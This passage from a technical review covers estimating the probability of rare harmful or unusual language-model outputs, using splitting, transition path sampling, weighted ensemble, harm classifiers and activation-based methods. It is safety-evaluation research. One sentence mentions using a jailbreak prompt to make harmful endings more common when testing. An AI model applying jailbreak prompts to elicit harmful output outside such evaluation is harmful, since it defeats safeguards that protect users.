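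These figures also overstate how well the samplers would perform in real use. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and both samplers often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve, $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$, and used the true probabilities to choose the constants. Parulekar and Liu object that someone estimating an unknown probability would have no true values to fit the curve to.

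### Regenerating the end of a response

When the particles are a model's responses, keeping the beginning of a response and having the model write a new ending is a better move than swapping single tokens.

Take a response $x$ of fixed length $T$, and leave the prompt out of the notation. Choose a number $r$ uniformly from $0$ to $T-1$, keep the first $r$ tokens, written $x_{\le r}$, and sample the rest from the model to get $x'$. The old and new responses share their first $r$ tokens, so their probabilities factor as

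$$P(x)=P(x_{\le r})\,P(x_{>r}\mid x_{\le r}),\qquad P(x')=P(x_{\le r})\,P(x'_{>r}\mid x_{\le r}).$$

The probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$ with this cut is $\frac1T P(x'_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})$, and the probability of the reverse proposal is $\frac1T P(x_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})$. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio is therefore

$$\frac{P(x_{\le r})\,P(x'_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})\;\cdot\;\frac1T P(x_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})}{P(x_{\le r})\,P(x_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})\;\cdot\;\frac1T P(x'_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})}=1.$$

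The token probabilities in the acceptance ratio cancel, so the algorithm accepts the new response exactly when it scores at least $L$. Detailed balance holds for each value of $r$ separately, so it also holds when $r$ is random. The user needs a model that can continue a partial response, but doesn't need its token probabilities.

Real responses vary in length. Let $|x|$ be the number of tokens in $x$, including the marker that ends it. A uniform choice now picks a given cut with probability $1/|x|$ in one direction and $1/|x'|$ in the other, and the acceptance probability becomes

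$$\mathbf 1[S(x')\ge L]\;\min\left\{1,\frac{|x|}{|x'|}\right\}.$$

If the new text meets the level, a move from 50 tokens to 200 therefore succeeds a quarter of the time, and a move from 200 to 50 always succeeds. Without this correction, a 200-token response would appear four times too often relative to a 50-token one. We can avoid the correction by drawing $r$ from a fixed range as long as the longest allowed response and leaving $x$ unchanged whenever $r$ falls past the end of $x$.

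In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of cut to sample text that obeys a formal grammar. Restricting a model to grammatical outputs is mathematically the same as restricting it to a level. In one of their tasks, writing test files for a database program, only 2 of 500 ordinary samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were valid. They write the new endings with a decoder that blocks ungrammatical tokens, so every proposal is valid. The acceptance ratio still has to include the decoder's probabilities, because they differ from the model's. A judge's score provides no comparable list of tokens to block. Their proof that the chain converges requires the cut to fall before the first token some of the time, so that the whole text can change.

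### Why the opening hardly changes

A cut before the first token is allowed, but it almost never leads anywhere. Let $h_r$ be the probability that a fresh continuation of the first $r$ tokens reaches level $L$. This is the acceptance probability for a cut at $r$. Averaged over particles that follow the correct distribution at the level, it equals

$$\frac{\mathbb E[h_r^2]}{P(S\ge L)},$$

where the expectation is over ordinary responses from the model. At $r=0$ nothing remains of the old text, $h_0=P(S\ge L)$, and the average acceptance is just $P(S\ge L)$. It never falls as $r$ grows, and it reaches 1 if the whole text stays.

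Suppose responses are 100 tokens long and one in 100,000 reaches the level. A move can change the first token only if it cuts at $r=0$ and regenerates the whole response. The algorithm chooses that cut once in 100 moves, and the new response reaches the level once in 100,000 tries, so a chain needs ten million moves on average to replace its opening. Direct Monte Carlo would find a response above the level in about 100,000 samples.

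Late cuts succeed far more often than early ones but rewrite only the last few words, so a high acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose the first ten tokens of a 100-token response determine whether it passes, and each cut point is equally likely. The 90 cuts that preserve those tokens all succeed, so the acceptance rate is at least 90%, but none of them changes anything that affects the score.

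Splitting suffers less from this than a single chain would. Together, the survivors at each level have many openings in roughly the right proportions, so no single chain has to visit them all. But an opening that dies out at a high level is unlikely to return. It therefore makes sense to use many particles and to spend more of the moves at the early levels, where a complete rewrite still has a reasonable chance of passing.

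### Transition path sampling on a story model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) tested regeneration moves on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. The technique comes from physics and chemistry, where it is called transition path sampling and is used to regenerate the trajectories of physical systems. The model generated each 100-token completion at temperature 1 from the same story opening, which breaks off after "rhinoc".

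They studied extreme values of two quantities. One was the log-probability of the completion. The other was the automated readability index (ARI), a measure of reading difficulty:

$$\text{ARI}=4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}}+0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-21.43.$$

An ARI of 1 corresponds to readers aged about five or six, and 14 to university students. A high ARI is a kind of failure for a model meant to write for small children.

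Their method has no levels. It multiplies the model's distribution by an exponential factor, which makes extreme values of the chosen quantity $\phi$ more common:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

A negative $\lambda$ favors high values of $\phi$, and a positive one favors low values. The model's probabilities cancel as before, so the chain accepts a regenerated ending with probability $\min\{1,e^{-\lambda(\phi(x')-\phi(x))}\}$. In an example from their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues start from a sentence about the sky with an ARI of −3.86. The chain automatically accepts a proposal with an ARI of 2.26. The next proposal has an ARI of 0.91 and an 87% chance of acceptance, but the chain rejects it. A level at 2 would have ruled this proposal out, whereas this rule would usually accept it.

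Each chain made 40,000 moves at each of ten values of $\lambda$, in order of increasing strength, and separate chains covered the high and low extremes. This produced 400,000 samples per value, which implies ten parallel chains. Dorman and colleagues dropped the first tenth of each chain's moves at each value. They also discarded all samples for any value of $\lambda$ where the Gelman–Rubin statistic reached 1.1. This statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it approaches 1 when the chains agree.

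To turn these samples back into probabilities under the original model, they used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). This method pools all $N$ samples and gives each one a weight:

$$\hat P(A)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}w(x_n)\,\mathbf 1[x_n\in A],\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{-\lambda_j\phi(x)}/Z(\lambda_j)}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the share of samples drawn with $\lambda_j$. A text that the altered distributions made much more common gets a correspondingly small weight. The constants $Z(\lambda_j)$ are unknown, but each is the average of $e^{-\lambda_j\phi(x)}$ under the original model, so the same weighted sum can estimate it. That gives one equation per constant, and the program solves them together. Neighboring values of $\lambda$ must produce overlapping sets of texts to link one part of the range to the next. Like the levels in splitting, the steps from one $\lambda$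 to the next divide a huge ratio into manageable ones.

To compare the two methods fairly, Dorman and colleagues gave each about 400 million generated tokens per quantity. Direct Monte Carlo produced 4.2 million completions. Transition path sampling produced about 8 million, because an average move regenerates only half the text. MBAR also used 200,000 direct samples. The slides report probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from about a million samples, a claimed $10^8$-fold improvement over direct sampling.

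That figure compares the smallest probability the method reached with the roughly $10^{-6}$ that a million direct samples can reach. It does not measure the saving at equal accuracy, and direct samples cannot check an estimate near $10^{-14}$. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains in their error analysis, some tail estimates changed by almost their full size. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably the right order of magnitude.

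The high-ARI completions were not sophisticated prose. One introduces a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeats "ru" more than fifty times. The formula treats such a run as one very long word, and the model assigns it a surprisingly high probability. The estimates do show how often the ARI is extreme, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know how often the model writes like a university textbook.

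Strongly biased chains also got stuck in these repetitive texts, because almost any new ending scored lower. Capping the ARI at 15 helped. Splitting might also help, because it weights texts above a level only by their probability under the model, so a chain is not penalized for moving to a lower score that is still above the level. Dorman and colleagues did not test this.

They do suggest several ways to improve the proposals. An infilling model, which writes text to fit both what comes before and what comes after, could change the opening while keeping the rest. A smaller model could write the new endings more cheaply, and a jailbreak prompt could make harmful endings more common. If another model or prompt with distribution $Q$ writes the ending, the acceptance ratio for fixed-length text at a level becomes

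$$\frac{P(x'_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})\;Q(x_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})}{P(x_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})\;Q(x'_{>r}\mid x_{\le r})}.$$

The user then needs token probabilities from both distributions. Long endings can also make this ratio extremely small, because small differences between the distributions multiply over every regenerated token.

### How long do chains stay stuck?

Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains that repeatedly blank out one token and let BERT refill it, each for 10,000 steps at temperature 1. They found 17 traps, which are stretches where the text's meaning barely changed. The traps lasted 671 steps on average, and the longest, a row of fifteen periods, lasted 4,950. The chains eventually moved on, and most had lost their original topic by the end.

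Their theory explains why temperature matters. If each token only weakly influences the others, a text of $n$ tokens needs on the order of $n\log n$ updates before it no longer depends much on its starting point. If the tokens strongly constrain one another, the time needed to escape an arrangement of tokens can grow exponentially as the temperature falls. In a test on a similar model, RoBERTa, pairs of chains that started from different passages and used the same random choices began to meet within 10,000 steps at temperatures of around 1.5 to 2. Longer texts needed higher temperatures. Someone estimating how often a model misbehaves at temperature 1 can't just raise the temperature, because that changes the distribution being sampled.

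None of those chains had to stay above a level. Rejecting proposals that fall below one slows a chain further. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that if every rewrite succeeds with the same probability $a$, the chain's spectral gap, a measure of how fast it converges, is multiplied by $a$. In an idealized case where the score treats $n$ sentences separately, the distance from the target distribution after $m$ attempted rewrites is at most $n e^{-am/n}$. For a text of 20 sentences, bringing this bound down to 0.05 takes about 120 attempts if all of them succeed, and about 12,000 if one in a hundred does. Real text could take much longer because its sentences depend on each other.

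*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which uses Metropolis–Hastings to draw better answers from language models, warns that the number of steps a chain needs can grow exponentially when it starts in a poor place, especially with long texts. The paper addresses this by using a series of intermediate distributions and starting each chain from samples of the previous one. Splitting already works this way, since each level starts from the survivors of the one before.

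## What can score an unfinished text?

When splitting works by branching, the algorithm uses a score to choose which partial responses to copy before they are finished. Whether this saves any computation depends mostly on that score.

### The prefix value

Fix a prompt, and let $x_{1:t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of a response and $A$ the rare event. The prefix value is the probability that the model, continuing from those tokens, ends up in $A$:

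$$\psi_t(x_{1:t})=P(A\mid x_{1:t}).$$

The probability that the finished text will show the behavior, given the tokens so far, starts at $p$, the probability we want to estimate, and is 1 or 0 after the last token. In between, it can rise or fall with each token, but its average over the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities for them, equals its current value.

The prefix value is the ideal score because two partial texts with the same value are interchangeable. Suppose two particles have prefix values of 0.01 and 0.000001, and each carries weight $w$, the share of probability it represents. Together they add about $0.01w$ to the expected estimate. If they have the same score, the algorithm may drop one at random and double the weight of the other, which leaves either $0.02w$ or $0.000002w$. The average is still right, but half the time the run loses nearly all of the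 two particles' expected contribution. If both had a prefix value of 0.005, dropping either one would leave that contribution at $0.01w$.

To set levels, a score only has to rank partial texts in the same order as their prefix values, not equal those values. Weighted ensemble sorts partial texts into bins, then copies or drops particles until each bin has about the same number, adjusting their weights so that the estimate stays right on average. Liu and colleagues point out that the score therefore only has to separate texts with different chances of producing the behavior.

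Nobody knows the prefix values in advance. Each is a small probability, so direct Monte Carlo would need many samples to estimate it. Estimating a value of $10^{-4}$ to within 10% would take about a million continuations, and a run would need an estimate for each of its thousands of particles.

Prefix values also differ between models. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. A score fitted to one model's responses may therefore predict another's poorly.

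### Where harm classifiers go wrong

The classifier that already judges finished outputs can also score unfinished ones without extra training. Its score measures the right quantity once the text is complete. Before then, it mostly measures how harmful the text is so far, but splitting requires an estimate of how harmful the text will become.

Early in a response, a classifier has little text to judge. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five safety classifiers on complete responses and tested them on partial ones, measuring performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect classifier scores 1 on this measure, and a random one would score about 0.036 here because 3.6% of the test responses were harmful. The best classifier, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 with only the prompt, about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 with only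 the prompt, but a prompt-only score can't distinguish between particles in the fixed-prompt problem, where they all have the same prompt.

Even the result at 30% may overstate the classifier's performance. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. A classifier could do well on such data and still miss a response that begins with several sentences of background or disclaimers.

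The score can also rank unfinished texts in the wrong order. A response that restates a dangerous request before refusing it may look worse after ten tokens than one that opens politely and then complies. Liu and colleagues show a similar reversal in stories that begin "Once upon a time, there was a", where the rare event is a toxicity score of at least 7. After 12 tokens, two versions of a story about a mouse scored 1.36 and 1.02, and the version that survived finished at 1.53. A story about a stubborn donkey had dropped to −4.13 after eight tokens and was at 0.68 after 12, but its two endings scored 9.29 and 8.28.

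Another problem is that many classifiers report a probability. They compute it from a logit $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns large differences between logits into tiny differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Logits of 7 and 9.29 become 0.9991 and 0.9999, while −6 and −12 become 0.0025 and 0.000006. Rounding to two decimals makes the two scores in each pair equal, and bins of equal width would group them together even without rounding.

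Using the logit itself avoids this plateau and keeps the ranking. Liu and colleagues do this for their toxicity classifier and place bin boundaries at the median score, the top quarter, the top eighth and so on up to the top 1/2,048, so the bins are narrowest where high scores are rare. But a logit can't add information the classifier lacks. Two of their four-token openings, about a dog named Spot and a girl named Sarah, scored −5.88 and −6.00, and there is little reason to think the difference is meaningful.

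### Training on partial text

A classifier can learn directly from unfinished responses. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes one trained on 29,000 prompt–response pairs, with labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses. It reached a macro F1 score (an average over the harmful and harmless classes that penalizes both misses and false alarms) above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of the response. Token labels are hard to get right, and the *SingProbe* researchers found substantial noise when they checked one set by hand. Such labels also mark where harm begins, not the probability that it will begin.

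Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train StreamGuard, a classifier that reads only text, on a target much closer to the prefix value. For each partial response, they sample 16 continuations, four from each of four models, and use the average score from a safety classifier as the target. On 813 unsafe responses, the eight-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence and never flagged 4.9%. However, in 91% of the unsafe responses, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the response.

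It would take less work to give every prefix the label of the finished response. Kavumba and colleagues reject this because it marks openings such as "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. The copied labels would average out correctly if the responses were sampled from the model under test, because the share of responses starting with "The" that end badly is the value of that prefix. But moderation datasets contain a far higher share of unsafe responses than the model would normally produce, so a classifier trained on them would learn the dataset's proportions instead.

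Sampling continuations often fails to distinguish between prefixes when the event is rare. A prefix with a value of $10^{-3}$ produces no harmful response among 16 continuations 98% of the time. Its target is then close to zero, as is the target for a prefix with a value of $10^{-5}$, which is a hundred times lower. Kavumba and colleagues also sample at temperature 0.7 instead of 1, and their four models may behave differently from the one under test. Twist functions address the possible mismatch between models by learning from the tested model's own continuations. They steer sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that extend, weight and resample a population of partial texts.

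### Signals inside the model

As a model writes, it computes hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers, one for each token at each layer. The model calculates next-token probabilities from these vectors, so the hidden states may show where a response is heading before the text does.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, trained a predictor of the final verdict on a response, using the hidden states at the first generated token. They had two language models answer prompts from five safety benchmarks and kept the responses on which three judge models agreed. The predictor selects the hidden-state dimensions most useful to a linear classifier, averages those that vary together, and passes the averages to a small neural network. For Llama-3.1-8B on the HarmEval benchmark, selection and averaging reduced 92,160 numbers to 648.

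There the predictor was right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 60% for always guessing the more common verdict. The best text classifiers, which saw the prompt and the first ten tokens, were right 75.6% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 86 responses, which would mean the predictor got three more right than the best text classifiers.

Some of the more impressive results rest on even less evidence. With Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, the hidden-state predictor had an F1 score of 83.1% and a text classifier had 49.7%. These scores are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, where the predictor flagged the harmful response and one harmless one, and the text classifier labeled every response harmless.

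Wang and colleagues also applied the first-token predictor at later positions without retraining it. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable for Llama-3.1-8B and declined for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was lower on the hidden state from just before the first token, which suggests that the first token adds information beyond the prompt.

All of these tests compare responses to different prompts. A predictor can do well on them by recognizing which prompts the model tends to answer, whereas splitting has to compare continuations of the same prompt. In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the first token fixed and shifted its hidden state away from the direction associated with harm. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%. A shift in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, so only about half of the drop seems specific to the harm direction.

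Suppose a predictor of this quality worked within one prompt and, early in generation, flagged 80% of the partial texts that will end in the rare event and 20% of all the others. Flagged texts would then have an average prefix value of about $4p$, and the rest about $p/4$. Flagged texts make up about a fifth of the total, but the best division gives them half the particles. This reduces the variance to about 64% of that of direct Monte Carlo, so the same accuracy takes about a third fewer samples. A single early forecast with 80% accuracy is therefore useful, but large savings need much sharper scores or useful information at several points during generation.

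### The toxic-story experiment

Liu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping partial texts in weighted ensemble. They used TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model related to the story model that Dorman and colleagues tested, to generate 20 tokens after a prompt in which a girl tries to open an old cabinet. The rare event was a toxicity logit of at least 3. They estimated its probability at $1.24\times10^{-5}$ from 1,048,576 direct Monte Carlo samples. Each weighted ensemble run used 14,336 particles and regrouped them every four tokens.

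The algorithm grouped particles by hidden state, using either the average of the vectors over the tokens written so far or only the latest vector. It compressed the result to 32 dimensions and divided the particles into 12 clusters. This requires no training on harmful text, and the clusters are not ordered from safe to harmful. The clustering only ensures that unusual openings get as many particles as common ones. After the eighth token, the algorithm switched to the toxicity score, which by then was based on more text.

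The table gives the results over 40 runs. The row for direct Monte Carlo is calculated from the reference probability.

| Grouping | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero | Final stories in the event | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo, no grouping | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Random bins | $7.0\times10^{-5}$ | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score throughout | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
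| Layer 3, latest token, then score | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Layers 3 and 4, latest token, then score | $2.1\times10^{-5}$ | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, all tokens, then score | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

The gain is the number of direct samples that one weighted ensemble sample is worth. It excludes the extra computation for scoring and clustering. With random bins, copying and dropping only add noise, so the method does much worse than direct Monte Carlo.

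The toxicity score alone filled the final population with toxic stories, yet its gain was only 0.38. A high hit rate is compatible with a poor estimate, because the hits may descend from a few openings and represent only part of the event's probability. Liu and colleagues measure this weakness at each checkpoint $k$, a point at which the algorithm regroups the particles, by

$$C_k=\sum_b\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,H_b.$$

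Here $\pi_b$ is the probability that an ordinary partial text falls into bin $b$, $\alpha_b$ is the share of particles assigned to that bin, and $H_b$ is the variance, among texts in the bin, of their prefix values at the next checkpoint. The sum of these contributions over the checkpoints, plus a term for the first few tokens, determines the variance of the estimate. A bin adds the most variance when it has high probability, receives few particles and contains texts whose prefix values at the next checkpoint will differ widely.

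The lowest toxicity bin fits that description. It holds about half the probability, but at least 12 bins share the particles equally, so it gets no more than a twelfth of them. Each particle there therefore represents at least six times as much probability as a direct sample. If one of them turns toxic in the last few tokens, as the donkey story does, it alone adds more than 30 times the true probability to the estimate. If none does, the estimate is probably too low.

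$H_b$ depends on unknown prefix values, so Liu and colleagues estimate each particle's value by adding up the final weights of its toxic descendants and dividing by the particle's own weight. With these estimates, the versions with hidden states had lower $C_k$ than the toxicity score at most checkpoints, and $C_k$ often fell further after the switch. Random bins had a $C_k$ of zero throughout, but only because almost no particle had toxic descendants, so there was no variation to measure.

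The standard deviations are the most informative part of the comparison. The average estimates ranged from $1.19\times10^{-5}$ to $2.14\times10^{-5}$, but the reference value comes from only about 13 hits and has a relative error of about 28%. Even the best version's average over 40 runs is uncertain by about 25%. The gains are also rough, because a few unusually large estimates can dominate the variance. Liu and colleagues tried more than a dozen representations, most with several switching rules, and the table shows some of the better performers. Still, the selected hidden-state versions had gains above 1 on all four story openings, while the gain from the toxicity score alone fell below 1 on two.

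At best, using the hidden states roughly halved the number of samples needed. A 10% error would take about 3.7 million stories, compared with 8.1 million for direct Monte Carlo. More visibly, a run of this size almost never returned zero. The standard deviation of its estimate was still 1.6 times the true probability, so one run gives only a rough estimate.

### Models behind an API

Users who reach a model only through an API usually cannot see its hidden states. They can still run weighted ensemble if the API lets them submit a partial response for the model to continue. The estimate is unbiased with any grouping of the partial responses, so lacking the hidden states only makes the estimate less efficient.

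The simplest option is to use the judge's score from the start. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, using 1,024 particles and five runs per request. For three requests with reference probabilities of 2.59%, 3.79% and 0.25%, the estimates had standard deviations of 0.41, 1.18 and 0.15 percentage points. Direct Monte Carlo with 1,024 samples would have had standard deviations of about 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16 points. Five runs are too few for a precise comparison, but they show no clear advantage for the judge's score.

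A text-only forecaster such as StreamGuard is a promising alternative because it predicts future harm without needing access to the tested model's internals. However, Kavumba and colleagues built it to stop harmful responses, and using it to guide splitting would raise the problem of telling apart prefixes whose values are all tiny. Users could also group partial texts with a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Liu and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

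## Can splitting run on a model's activations?

In the weighted ensemble experiments, the particles were partial texts, and hidden states only helped decide which ones to copy. Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the hidden states themselves, also called activations, as the particles. Because activations are continuous, GA-AMLS can use the random walks that worked for images.

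GA-AMLS addresses the random-prompt problem with argmax decoding. When a model has read a prompt $x$, its final layer holds an activation $f(x)$ for the last token, which in the models tested is a list of 512 numbers. Two simple operations turn this list into logits. LayerNorm rescales it to a standard size, and multiplication by the unembedding matrix gives one logit $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The model outputs the target token $t$ when $z_t$ is the largest, so the probability we want is

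$$p=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[z_t(f(x))>\max_{i\ne t}z_i(f(x))\Big].$$

Once we have an activation, checking this condition takes little more than one matrix multiplication, however many layers the model has.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

Working with activations also removes the need to find a prompt that triggers the event. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so any method that searches for one will estimate the probability as zero. But the hash behaves like a random number, so the probability of getting the chosen one is easy to estimate.

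Wu and Hilton had already built an estimator on activations, called quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It works as follows.

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and linearly transforming them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output $t$, and note its direction.
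4. Split each whitened activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$ at right angles to it.
5. Pair every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of the $n^2$ pairs for which $a+b$ makes the model output $t$.

With 65,536 activations there are about 4.3 billion pairs, so QLD can return estimates as low as $2.3\times10^{-10}$. The program sorts the values of $a$ and finds which of them would succeed for each $b$, so it doesn't have to check each pair.

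The pairing is valid only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a large enough $a$, one in 1,000 has a suitable $b$, and the event requires both. QLD would estimate the event's probability as one in a million. If the two never occur together in real prompts, the true probability is zero, and if they always do, it is one in 1,000. A larger $n$ would not correct either error.

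QLD also works best when $a$ and $b$ contribute about equally to the event. If an event of probability $10^{-8}$ depended on $a$ alone, a sample of 65,536 prompts would almost certainly contain no $a$ large enough to cause it, and pairing could not create one.

### How GA-AMLS works

GA-AMLS replaces the pairing with splitting. It first whitens 65,536 activations. In the raw activations, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, so a step small enough for most would hardly move those few. After whitening, one step size suits every coordinate.

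The score is the margin by which the target's logit exceeds its closest rival,

$$s(u)=z_t(u)-\max_{i\ne t}z_i(u),$$

where the program converts the whitened activation $u$ back to its original form before computing the logits. The rare event is $s(u)\ge0$. This is the same kind of score that Webb and colleagues used for images.

A Markov chain also needs a formula for the distribution it should preserve, and nobody has one for activations. Parulekar and Liu substitute a distribution that they call the prior. It treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom:

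$$\pi(u)\propto\prod_{j=1}^{512}\Big(1+\frac{u_j^2}{5}\Big)^{-3}.$$

This distribution has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. A coordinate falls more than six units from zero about once in 540 draws, compared with once in 500 million for a standard normal. Only the center and covariance matrix come from the data, and the shape and unit scale are fixed in advance. A Student-t variable with unit scale and five degrees of freedom has variance 5/3, so the prior is also somewhat wider than the whitened activations, which have variance 1.

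The run begins with 2,000 real activations. At each level it keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each one 900 times. The moves use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which adds a drift to the random step:

$$u'=u+h\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi.$$

Here $h$ sets the step size and $\xi$ is standard normal noise. For this prior, the drift in coordinate $j$ is proportional to $-6u_j/(5+u_j^2)$, which always points toward zero. The "gradient" in the method's name is the gradient of the prior. It keeps particles near typical activations, and only the rising levels steer them toward the target token.

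Each proposal must stay above the current level and pass the Metropolis–Hastings test. During the first 126 moves at each level, the program adjusts $h$ so that about 57% of proposals succeed, which is the theoretical optimum for this algorithm in high dimensions. It then keeps $h$ fixed.

The estimate is the product of the fractions of particles that passed each level. When each fraction is 0.4, an event of probability $10^{-9}$ takes 23 levels and about 41 million proposed moves to estimate. If every particle were an independent draw, the relative sampling error would be only about 13%.

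Parulekar and Liu chose the prior and the moves using 100 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which direct Monte Carlo can measure with fairly little compute. Someone with a new model could choose them the same way. Configurations with a normal prior had a median loss about five times that of matching configurations with the Student-t prior. The best random-walk version had about twice the loss of the best Langevin version, even though it made 1,500 moves per level and the Langevin version made 750.

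### Lower bias, wider scatter

Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's benchmark of small transformers, where the target tokens have probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Unlike the importance samplers MHIS and ITGIS, QLD didn't produce estimates of zero, but it usually overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The GA-AMLS estimates were centered closer to the true values but were more spread out.

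In a follow-up with 264 combinations of token, model and distribution, the standard deviation of the error across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000), compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. But when Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on the same token, the estimates typically differed by 0.1 powers of ten or less, so repeating a run gives almost no indication that its estimate is wrong.

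### Why the ranking depends on the loss

Which method did better depends on how the loss treats underestimates. Parulekar and Liu introduce the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss to make this choice explicit. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu don't need the fitted curve that Wu and Hilton used. The factor in front makes a given relative error cost about the same at every probability. The exponent $\alpha$ controls the balance between the two kinds of error. At $\alpha=1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs as much as one ten times too high. At $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss from the original benchmark. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the costs are:

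| Estimate | Loss at $\alpha=1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At $\alpha=2$, a few large underestimates can outweigh all the other errors. A method that got 99 tokens exactly right but underestimated one by a factor of 1,000 would have an average loss of 9.9, compared with 5.9 for a method that overestimated all 100 by the same factor.

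The measured averages follow this pattern:

| Loss | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1.5$ | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| $\alpha=1.5$ | 2 | 453 | 443 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| $\alpha=1.5$ | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

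Under the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS clearly leads on two models and nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD leads on all three when the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The near tie is due to the hexadecimal prompts, where the symmetric loss was 273 for GA-AMLS and 66 for QLD. Over the other seven distributions, the average was 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD might suit audits for catastrophic risks because it tends to overestimate. But its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds. Its loss of 2,017 on the two-layer model is far too large to come from overestimates alone, so some of its estimates must have been much too low.

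Wu and Hilton had ranked both importance samplers above QLD. The ranking changed partly because Wu and Hilton's fitted curve had turned the samplers' estimates of zero into positive ones. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had wrongly rejected some valid solutions when searching for the shortest vector.

None of these results is good in absolute terms. A method that was wrong by a factor of about 110 every time would have a symmetric loss of 17.3. Guessing $10^{-7}$ for every token in this benchmark would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, so the loss could not exceed 16.2, which is below every average in the table for $\alpha=1.5$. This constant guess relies on knowing the range of the targets, which a real user would not know, and it cannot distinguish one token from another. Still, an estimator has to beat it before anyone can rely on its individual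 estimates.

GA-AMLS also outperforms QLD mainly on the rarer tokens. On tokens with fewer than 2,000 hits in the reference sample (probabilities below about $5\times10^{-7}$), it had the lower symmetric loss on all three models. On more common tokens, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models. The reference values for the rarest tokens are noisy, but GA-AMLS also did better on tokens with 50 to 200 hits, where that noise is at most about 14%.

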